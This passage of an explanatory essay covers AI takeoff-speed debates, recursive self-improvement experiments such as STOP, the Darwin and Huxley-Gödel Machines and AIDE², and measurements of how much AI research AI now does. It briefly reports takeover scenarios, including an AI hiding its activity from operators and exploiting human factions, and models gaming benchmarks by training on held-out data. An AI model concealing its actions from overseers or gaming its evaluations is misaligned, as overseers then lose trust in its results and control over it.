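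As a test, Christiano predicted that world output would double over a four-year period that ended before the first one-year doubling began. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that output currently takes about 25 years to double, which is growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, a rate the world economy has never approached.

"Slow" is a misleading name for this. An economy whose doubling time fell from eight years to four, then two, then one would pass Christiano's test, even though it would be on a curve that goes to infinity. He allows for this kind of growth, and thinks AI could at some point double the speed of AI research, double it again six months later and again three months after that. He disputes only that AI would jump to that stage from having little effect on the world. He also puts the chance of a fast takeoff,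 one that fails his test, at about one in three.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay in a long written exchange. Yudkowsky accepted that strong AI would have precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. He could think of no cryptocurrency that had most of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly at a fifth of the speed of their first aeroplane. He also argued that an AI able to hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators will still behave well, but may stop doing so once it can hide everything.

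He also thought world output was the wrong thing to measure, because regulations and slow institutions would keep weaker AI from affecting it much. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day, but approving it takes far longer, so designing it faster changes little. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI powerful enough to ignore the regulators killed everyone. Christiano answered that there was plenty of room for AI to improve factories, robots, solar panels and chips, and that some countries would surely allow it.

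This makes the test less useful. If output doubles in four years, Christiano is right. But AI could also progress smoothly without that doubling if regulation kept it from raising output, so people who wait for economic growth as a warning could wait too long.

Yudkowsky's main precedent was again the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so a simple change could produce a huge gain in it. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so he argued that they should find such changes early, while the gains are still small.

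Yudkowsky agreed that developers select for different things than evolution did, but thought this missed the lesson he had drawn in 2008, that some small changes to a mind make it far more general and a developer might come across one just as evolution did. In a later discussion of whether simple changes would make chimps or other animals better at accumulating culture, one contributor said that such changes very probably exist and that the disagreement is over whether AI developers would overlook them. Large companies that test thousands of ideas are less likely than evolution was to overlook a change that is easy to test. They could still miss one that only helps in combination with others, or only in a very large system.

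### How surprising AlphaGo was

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, years before many experts had expected it. Yudkowsky treated this as a clear case of a sudden jump. A week after the first exchange, a conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky took up the numbers. (Ajeya Cotra is an AI forecaster.)

Christiano measured progress in stones, the unit of handicap in Go. Programs gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. The first version of AlphaGo was roughly on trend, since it was four or five stones better than the best programs of four years earlier and one of those stones came from using more computing power. Later versions were ahead of the trend. DeepMind's strongest was about 3,200 rating points above the best program of 2012, which at the usual gain of about 200 points a year was 16 years of progress in about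 five. Christiano first estimated that it was five or six years ahead of schedule, then revised this to about ten after rechecking the figures.

Yudkowsky suspected that stones were a measure chosen in hindsight to make the curve look smooth. Christiano replied that his progress chart dated from before AlphaGo, and that by "stone" he meant a fixed number of rating points.

By the end they nearly agreed on the size of the jump but still disagreed about its cause. Christiano attributed it to neglect. He argued that progress is easy where few people have tried, and that a single programmer could write a leading Go program before DeepMind assigned a large team to the problem. He expected companies to spend trillions of dollars on AI before it could automate its own development, leaving no such easy gains. He conceded that if AI's ability to improve AI rose as AlphaGo's play did, the takeoff would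 be extremely fast. Yudkowsky replied that a big industry can still neglect some approaches, and that someone might spend a billion dollars on one that nobody else had tried with $100 million.

The atomic bomb was the hardest example for Christiano. He called it the outer limit of what seemed plausible for AI. But even the bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars in today's money, and he thought it no coincidence that the country that spent most on weapons built it. On that view, a sudden jump would favour whoever was already largest.

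### Jumps in 37 technologies

Each man accused the other of choosing convenient examples. The research group AI Impacts had tried to avoid this by collecting cases systematically. Grace (2020) reports the results for 37 technological trends in *Discontinuous progress in history*.

For each trend, the researchers chose something measurable, such as the speed of a message or the size of a ship, and worked out how fast it had been improving. They expressed any sudden advance as the number of years it would have taken at the old rate. If a quantity had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 300 at once, that would be a jump of about 150 years. Ten events clearly contributed more than a century of progress at once, including the first nuclear weapons.

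One of the largest jumps came in 1858 with the first transatlantic telegraph cable. AI Impacts calculates that it increased the speed of sending a short message across the ocean by as much as 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. But the cable failed after a few weeks, and lasting service began only with another cable in 1866. A leap on one measure can therefore come well before a leap in usefulness, as Christiano would expect. Neither cable gave its owners power over the rest of the world.

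The number of jumps depends heavily on the method. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* counts 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, from 63 separate events, before narrowing the list to the ten that were both large and robust. The tonnage of British warships made eleven such jumps between 1637 and 1876 if one assumes that the earlier trend was a straight line or an exponential, but these disappear if one assumes a curve that was already speeding up.

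The researchers mostly picked technologies that seemed likely to contain jumps, so ten out of 37 probably overstates the chance that a randomly chosen technology will have one. The study shows that large jumps are uncommon but do happen, so gradual progress is not a law. It can't establish whether AI is one of the exceptions, and it measures how far a technology advanced, not how far its inventor got ahead of the nearest rival.

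### One winner in a slow takeoff

Many people took Christiano's picture to mean that no single project could gain a decisive advantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, disputed this in his 2019 post *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He accepted for the sake of argument that AI progress would be gradual and spread over many competitors, as in the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. He argued that a lead of the same length would then matter much more.

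Suppose a thirty-year lead was enough for one industrial power to defeat the others, as an army of 1940 would have beaten one of 1910. If progress were ten times faster, a three-year lead would be enough, and if it were a hundred times faster, a lead of less than four months would be. Three of the six gaps in Bostrom's table are at least three years, and five are at least four months. On these assumptions, an ordinary head start could be decisive without any sudden jump.

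The weak point in Kokotajlo's argument is that copying may speed up too. Rivals would also use AI to analyse the leader's products, reproduce its research and perhaps break into its computers. If they caught up ten times faster, the three years would shrink to a few months, and the leader would be no further ahead than industrial powers usually were. Bostrom himself observes that technology has spread faster and faster over the centuries. The argument works best for a leader that keeps its most important advances secret and uses them only in its own research.

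He also thought that a leader could win with a smaller advantage than Christiano supposed. Members of the reading group had discussed how Cortés and Pizarro each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Others objected that disease and large numbers of local allies had helped the Spanish. In a comment under *Superintelligence 7*, Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions, one of which it was advising. The conquests show that a small force can exploit divisions among its opponents, but they are weak evidence about how large a technical lead is needed, since nobody can say how the Spanish would have done without the epidemics.

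### Many services in place of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether a single AI would take the lead. His 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, published by Bostrom's institute, describes a world of "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a limited job, such as translating, designing a chip, checking a proof or developing new services, and people or companies combine them as needed.

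Recursive self-improvement still happens in Drexler's scenario, and people may eventually have little to do. But the improvement is spread across an industry of separate systems, none of which has to understand itself, rewrite itself or have any long-term goal. Drexler didn't claim that a single self-directed agent was impossible, but he thought developers could get the benefits of very capable AI without one. If somebody built one later, he thought, it would face a world that already had superhuman services.

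Katja Grace had made a related point in 2014. If different people controlled different copies of an AI, all the copies together might do more than the whole human race without giving anyone a decisive advantage.

Today's language models only partly fit Drexler's description. Companies sell them as a service to millions of customers with different aims. But one general model does jobs that he expected many specialised systems to do, and developers increasingly run it as an agent that pursues a task over hours or days. A developer can also withhold its best model from customers, who would then have many services to choose from while the company used a single system internally.

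### What a six-month lead is worth

If two projects follow the same path six months apart and neither learns from the other, the gap in ability between them depends on how fast ability is doubling at the time.

| Time ability takes to double | Leader's ability compared with the runner-up's |
|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.09 times |
| 1 year | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

Bostrom predicts a gap that is small for a long time and then becomes enormous. In his second worked example, a project six months behind has 79% of the leader's ability when the leader reaches the crossover. By the time the leader has improved a thousandfold, it is about 260 times as capable as the trailing project. Yudkowsky expects a more abrupt change. The runner-up may have nearly the same technology and be only days behind, but it will not have crossed a threshold that the leader has, so we can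 infer almost nothing from a narrow gap beforehand.

Christiano expects the gap between the leading project and its rivals to stay narrow, and to shrink as investment grows. He told Yudkowsky that if one system could take off in a day, some system years earlier could have taken off in a month, and would have done so first. Drexler's view implies many separate gaps, with one company ahead in chip design and another in medicine, unless a single owner gathers the best services and stops selling them.

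Kokotajlo's prediction depends on the runner-up's delay staying about the same while progress speeds up. If the time it takes capability to double falls from a year to three months and the delay stays at six months, the leader goes from being 1.4 times as capable as the runner-up to four times as capable. If the delay also falls by three-quarters, to six weeks, the leader is still only 1.4 times as capable.

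## Programs that rewrite their own code, 2023–2026

Since 2023, researchers have built programs that use a language model to rewrite their own code, as EURISKO once tried to rewrite its rules. Nearly all of them edit only the scaffold, not the model's weights. Scaffolds are quick to test, so a program can go through dozens of versions of itself in a week or two. The results are the best evidence so far on how much small, tested changes can improve a program.

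### A scaffold that edits itself

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) starts with a short program called an improver. It takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. An improver is also code, so it can work on itself. The new version then runs the next round.

STOP scored an improver by the quality of the solutions it produced on a practice task. In the main task, a hidden rule labeled strings of ten binary digits by whether certain positions contained an odd or even number of ones. Some of the labels were wrong, and the solution had to predict the labels of new strings. The language model, the tasks and the scoring stayed fixed.

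With GPT-4 as the model, average accuracy on unseen puzzles was higher after one to three rounds than at the start. GPT-4 wrote improvers that kept several good solutions instead of one, or that alternated between refining old ideas and trying new ones. Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of these improvers on five new tasks, and it beat the original on all of them. The score rose from 21% to 75% on a task that involves finding values that satisfy a long logical formula, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on another.

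With GPT-3.5, a weaker model, the same procedure made the program worse on average. GPT-3.5's first improver scored 65%, slightly above GPT-4's 61%, but only 3 of 25 runs improved it by at least 3%. The model's ideas were often reasonable, but it implemented them badly. Some of its improvers replaced random pieces of text in the code they were supposed to improve. This did little harm to a short puzzle solution but damaged the improver's own code, which was longer. Mixtral, another weaker model, also got worse, though more slowly.

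STOP seems to show the threshold Yudkowsky described in his nuclear pile analogy, since the same loop improved performance with one model and reduced it with another. But STOP could not have crossed that threshold on its own, because the difference lay in the model, which it could not change. Zelikman and colleagues therefore don't call it full recursive self-improvement.

### An archive of coding agents

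Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the idea to a complete coding agent, a language model with tools for writing and running software. Their system, the DGM, replaces the original Gödel machine's proofs with benchmark tests. Its first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. The DGM then repeated four steps 80 times:

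1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, which at first holds only the original.
2. A separate model reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and the strongest agents attempt up to 200. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent.

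The rule for picking a parent favours agents with high scores and few offspring. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where s is its score, from 0 to 1, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. If neither has children, an agent that scores 50% is about ten times as likely to be picked as one that scores 20%. Once the better agent has nine working children, the two are about equally likely. No agent's chance ever falls to zero unless it has a perfect score.

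On SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix reported problems in real software projects, the DGM's best agent solved 50% of the tasks, up from 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks. Among other changes, the agents rewrote their code so that they could view part of a file, replace a single passage, and make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The model's weights never changed, and the agents could not alter the archive, the rule for picking parents or the tests.

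Some of these gains carried over to other models. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5% of tasks in the best SWE-bench scaffold, up from 19% in the original. But the best Polyglot scaffold, which the DGM had developed with OpenAI's o3-mini, raised the scores of two Claude models by only about one percentage point each. Some of the DGM's changes had probably made up for weaknesses specific to o3-mini.

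### How far greedy steps go

To find out which parts of the design mattered, Zhang and colleagues changed one at a time.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

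The greedy version, which always edited the best agent so far, achieved about two-thirds of the full DGM's gain on both benchmarks. In the full DGM's SWE-bench run, the line of agents leading to the best one twice passed through a version that scored lower than its parent. A greedy search would have abandoned that line at the first drop. The archive kept such versions available for further edits, which let the DGM escape local optima without a radical redesign.

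The version without an archive did worst. Unlike the greedy version, it kept each working edit whether or not the edit helped, so one bad change held back every later version. The differences in the table are also based on few tasks. The full DGM beat the greedy version on Polyglot by four tasks out of 50. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though, because three runs of the full DGM averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Every version made one modest change at a time, so the table compares ways of combining small steps and cannot show how a complete redesign would have done.

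The fourth row is relevant to recursion. When the original agent made every edit, the DGM scored about ten points lower on each benchmark than the full version, and its progress on SWE-bench slowed early. Only 32.5% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full version. Improved agents were therefore better at modifying agents, at least when the job was coding. But the experiment did not control for computing power, and an agent that has learned to make several attempts at each task uses more of it.

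### Judging an agent by its descendants

The DGM is built on the assumption that agents with good benchmark scores are also good at improving themselves. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing the DGM's measure of each agent with the best score among that agent's descendants. The correlation was only 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. For instance, an edit that helps an agent diagnose its own failures might help every later version without raising the agent's current score.

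Their system, the HGM, therefore rates an agent by the share of attempted tasks that it and all its descendants have passed. Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tasks and its children pass 8 of 40, while agent B passes 8 of 20 and its children pass 24 of 40. A does better on its own, but the HGM is more likely to build on B, because B and its children have passed 53% of their tasks, while A and its children have passed only 33%. This measure had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with the later results. To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues excluded those results from the measure as far as they could.

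"Huxley-Gödel Machine" also proves that a system that knew the true value of each family of agents could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes, among other things, that proofs use no resources and that only the final agent matters. The Huxley-Gödel Machine can only estimate these values, and like the Darwin Gödel Machine, it does not change the model's weights.

Given the same number of task attempts, the HGM's best agent solved 56.7% of the 60 SWE-bench tasks and the DGM's solved 53.3%, a difference of only two tasks, which means little. The saving in processor time is more convincing. The HGM used 517 hours and the DGM 1,231, although some of the saving came from running edits and tests in parallel rather than from the family scores. On unseen tasks from a related benchmark, an agent from a longer run solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor and 39.6% for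 the leading human-designed agent running the same model.

The longer run also shows how much the results depend on the underlying model. Its first agent used GPT-5 mini and solved 53.2% of the full SWE-bench set before changing itself. The DGM had needed two weeks to reach 50% with an older model, on a smaller set of tasks. The HGM raised its score from 53.2% to 61.4% over 8,000 task attempts.

Other scaffold editors have also run into limits. The Self-Improving Coding Agent, a greedy system from 2025, got stuck in Wang and colleagues' comparison because it kept sending its model more text than the model could read. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists saturation of the scaffold as its system's main negative result. Live-SWE-Agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), is quicker because it revises its own tools while working on a task, so one turn of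 the loop can fit inside a single task.

### Changes to how models are trained

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Google's Gemini models to propose edits to a program, scores each edited version automatically, and keeps promising ones as starting points for more edits. It usually edits programs other than itself, and one of these was the code that multiplies large tables of numbers while Gemini trains. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made this code 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the code had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time.

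The saving feeds back into AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, but only when Google trains another model. If each new model led to another 1% saving, halving the training time would take 69 such savings. AlphaEvolve's greater promise is that it might find many of them at once.

Language models have also devised new learning methods, and Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, lists two examples from its own work. In 2024 a language model discovered DiscoPOP, a method for fine-tuning a model on preferences between answers, by writing and testing successive versions of the code. In 2025 the company's ShinkaEvolve system found a new formula for spreading work evenly across the specialised parts of some neural networks. Both discoveries change how a model learns, which is a deeper change than adding a tool to the scaffold, but each replaces only one formula in the training method. Agents that write and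 check the code of their own underlying models are still a later phase of Sakana AI's plan. The company has also seen self-modifications pass benchmarks and then fail in practical use.

The best-funded attempt to automate this kind of work comes from Recursive, a start-up led by Richard Socher, formerly of Salesforce, and Tim Rocktäschel, formerly of Google DeepMind. It had published no concrete technical results when it first raised money, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Machine Heart's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step* reports that the company's automated research system set records on three benchmarks later in 2026. NanoChat autoresearch and the NanoGPT speedrun test training code for small language models, and SOL-ExecBench tests code for graphics chips.

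In Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026), Socher said the system could "outperform years of human optimization" and that its advantage would compound. The records support the first claim for small models and chip code. They are not evidence of compounding, because the benchmarks score the code the system writes, and a system could set all three records without getting better at research.

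### Eight unattended days

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, is designed to improve research ability directly. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* as two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits code to raise a score, for example by making a trained model more accurate. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent and can change how it searches for ideas, what it remembers and how it chooses its final answer. The language models, the tasks and the rule for accepting a rewrite stay fixed.

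Every version of the research agent gets the same dollar budget for a given task, covering both its use of the language model and the running of its code. It can't win by spending more, as an agent in the DGM could. The outer loop also grades each version on data hidden from that version, a sensible precaution because several self-improving programs have raised their scores without doing better work.

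In eight days without human help, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing Weco's own research agent, which people had developed over two years and which scored 0.749. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites. The outer loop always edited the best version so far, so it found all these improvements without returning to weaker agents, as the DGM does. But the successes didn't come any faster as the agent improved. The seven accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85.

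Together, the small steps replaced most of the agent's original method. The original agent always refined its highest-scoring solution and reread the full history of its attempts each time. The final version divides its effort among five strategies, from cautious edits to aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best solution. It also reads a short summary instead of the full history. Across four further benchmarks, this cut the typical amount of text in each request to the model by a factor of 7 to about 50, which left more money for new attempts.

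One of the new features lowers the scores of solutions that might just have been lucky, but it leaves their order the same, so it never changed which one the agent chose. A loop that tests only the overall score can leave useless code like this in place, and Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which parts of the final agent matter.

The final agent matched or beat Weco's own agent on all four further benchmarks, none of which had influenced the run. Some of the largest gains were in weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the tasks AIDE² had used to select its agents. However, the version from step 47 did better than the final one on two of the four, so the last two accepted rewrites did not help on every benchmark.

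### Better at improving

Throughout those eight days, Weco's human-designed agent made all the rewrites, using a stronger model than the agents it rewrote. The run shows that an automated search can produce a better research agent. The argument for an intelligence explosion also requires the better agent to be better at producing the next one, which the run did not test.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines the "improver" as whatever proposes, tests and applies changes. The paper points out that a system can keep producing better agents while its improver stays the same. A fair test of a new improver would change nothing else, give the old and new improvers equal computing budgets, and compare how well the resulting agents do on unseen tasks.

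The clearest positive result comes from a successor to the DGM. In the original, a procedure written by people decided what each agent should try to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure part of the code that the agent can edit. The hyperagents first practised predicting which papers a conference would accept and designing rewards to train a simulated robot. The researchers then froze the improvers and gave each 50 attempts to build an agent for a new job, which was to mark solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

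From a starting score of zero, the original improver's median gain was also zero, while the practised ones produced agents that gave the right mark 63% of the time. Transferring only the improver produced a gain of 62 percentage points, compared with 10 for transferring only the part of the hyperagent that does the job. Practice had therefore made the improvers better at improving agents. They had learned to track scores across versions and to keep notes on what had worked. In one note, an improver recorded that a recent change had made the paper reviewer far too generous, and set out a correction for the next version.

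But the first agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required form, so part of the gain came from learning to put its answers in that form. In a longer comparison, the improvers edited themselves for 200 attempts. Those that started with practice reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a gap that could easily be chance. Practice gave them a head start, but there is little sign that it raised the level they finally reached. Zhang and colleagues agree that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

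Srikanth and colleagues tried a harder comparison, which they call the ignition test. They put the version of AIDE² from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with Weco's own agent. Each tried to improve the same research agent in three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for the step-47 version and 0.782 for Weco's agent. The step-47 version got close to its final level after about 20 steps and Weco's agent after about 40, which might mean that the step-47 version improved the research agent faster. Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs each too few to tell, and say that running enough to settle the question would be prohibitively expensive.

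Even a new improver that only matched the old one would be useful, because the loop could then continue without the human-designed agent that started it. But progress would accelerate only if the new improver were better by enough to make up for the remaining improvements being harder to find.

*Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which a language model rewrites the instructions for improving a robot agent's scaffold. The loop tests each new set of instructions in two short runs from the same starting scaffold. The runs end before progress levels off, because a good method and a mediocre one might both reach the same plateau. The model that writes the instructions sees the results of these runs, so the experiment also keeps a final set of tasks that the loop never uses.

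Two surveys from late 2026 reach similar conclusions. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, find that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but the studies they review do not yet show that self-improvement reliably accelerates. Liu and colleagues, writing in November, warn that gains in ability do not necessarily make a system better at improving itself. They see the main difficulties as finding which part of a system is holding it back and getting feedback reliable enough to guide the repair.

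Both surveys also cover systems that retrain their models, often on problems and solutions the models wrote themselves. The most direct tests of whether a system gets better at making improvements have kept the model frozen, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the DGM can achieve. They suggest letting a future version rewrite the code that trains its model, but left this out of their own work because of the cost. A company that trains leading models already pays that cost, and can use each model to help build the next.

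## How much AI research AI now does, 2025–2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, is among the fullest accounts any developer has given of how much it uses its own models in AI research. The company wrote that no AI system can yet design and build its own successor without people, but that Claude does a growing share of the work. Outside researchers have also tested what models can do, and people in the industry have estimated how much AI helps them. There is strong evidence that AI now does most of the coding at Anthropic, but how much this speeds up research is much less certain.

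### Who writes the code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

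The 80% figure may be too low, because Anthropic's records omit some of the lines Claude wrote, and the other 20% includes files that no person wrote. The company's leaders put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code. But the share of lines Claude wrote is a poor measure of how much of the thinking it did. If an engineer describes a change, rejects two attempts and accepts the third, every line still counts as Claude's.

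Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. They also came to correct its work less often. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judges whether each session succeeded, so the success rate could be too high if both copies miss the same mistakes.

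### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, half of them spent coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The coding shrinks from 50 days to 5, but the other work still takes 50 days, so the project takes 55 days, which is about 1.8 times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Yudkowsky used the same reasoning to explain why Engelbart's tools did so little for his team.

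| Share of the project spent coding | Whole project if coding is 10 times faster | Whole project if coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times faster | 1.3 times faster |
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 80% | 3.6 times faster | 5 times faster |
| 95% | 6.9 times faster | 20 times faster |

Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, so the company has Claude check every proposed change. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's website.

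Researchers can also use faster coding to write more code instead of finishing sooner, but each addition tends to add less to research output if other work doesn't increase too. Economists often assume that output is proportional to the product of its inputs, each raised to some power. If code and all other work matter equally, eight times as much code multiplies research output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If Claude writes two lines where a person would write one, the real increase in code is fourfold, and output only doubles.

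Nobody would have done some of this extra work without AI. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic would not have assigned a person to the job, so the fixes didn't save four years of anyone's time.

### What people report about their own work

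In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

The evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, most of them outside the leading AI companies, between February and April. It asked how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was threefold for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how METR phrased the question. Speed can rise more than value when people use AI for less important work. For example, a researcher might use it to quickly build an interactive data display that the project hardly needs.

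Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about a trial it had run in early 2025.

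In that trial, METR randomly assigned experienced open-source programmers to do some tasks with AI and some without. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. They used tools that predate today's autonomous agents, so the result is out of date as a measure of AI, but it is still a good reason to doubt people's estimates of their own speed-up. The trial has also become harder to repeat, because participants now lose more time when they have to work without AI.

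Staff surveys can also make AI seem less useful than it is. Anthropic cited one in its February 2026 risk report as evidence that its models were not close to automating research. METR's review of the report (2026) found that the survey had too few respondents and poorly framed questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence.

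### Longer tasks

Researchers can avoid self-reports by testing the models directly. METR gives models tasks that skilled people have also done, and records how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and in coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

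The same proportional increase in task length can be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as difficult for AI as tasks that take them 30, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This probably makes earlier progress look faster than it was. It affects the recent trend less, because Anthropic's models had already passed the easier range by early 2025. By the company's figures, they went from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half in early 2025.

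A larger problem is that the tasks may not represent real research well. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI with the time horizons implied by the same models' benchmark scores. At a success rate of 80%, the implied horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. The benchmark horizons are Naam's estimates, not METR's measurements, so the ratios are rough, but only an enormous error could explain gaps this large. A more likely reason is that work inside a company is messier than a test, with unclear goals and results that are hard to check.

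Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, similarly found that progress had sped up on three of the measures it examined, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, which suits reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts.

METR has started to include tasks without such checks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is a normal part of AI research, so the first result shows a gap in what AI can contribute. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving at tasks that are hard to score.

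### Choosing the next experiment

AI researchers use the phrase "research taste" for skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. It matters more as coding takes less effort, because somebody still has to decide which code is worth writing.

Anthropic tested part of this skill on real work. It found 129 moments in Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour. It gave various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

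The comparison favours the models, since Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision could have been better. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. If researchers took a wrong turn at one decision in ten, and the models won at the same rates as in these two tests, a model like Mythos Preview would have the better idea about a quarter of the time. That would be often enough to make it useful for second opinions, but too rarely to make it a good replacement for the researcher.

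In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) instead judged models by the results of their experiments. They wrote eight open-ended tasks typical of AI research, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same one for every model, writes the code and runs the experiments on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI, for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the models were measured against the best expert attempt.

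They scored each model by how much computing time it saved. If the expert needed 20 hours of computing time to reach a result and the model needed 10, its multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and an average attempt cost about a thirtieth as much as a human one. The multiplier of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

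In the same experiment, the quality of the models' final results, compared with the expert's, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. Models have recently become much quicker at reaching the expert's level, but their progress beyond it has been slower. The saving is still valuable to a company short of computing power for experiments.

TasteVal does not test how well models choose problems, and its tasks give quick, clear feedback. Some models also broke the rules to raise their scores, as EURISKO's H59 had done. Most often, they trained on data they were allowed to use only for checking. Jaffe and Sherburn removed the cases they found, and found none in the leading models' final submissions.

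Scoring how well a model chooses research problems is harder because experts disagree. Anthropic asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare pairs of research proposals, and built a test from 92 comparisons on which the raters agreed. It estimates that other researchers would agree with the test's answers only 77% of the time. The best model tested matched those answers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

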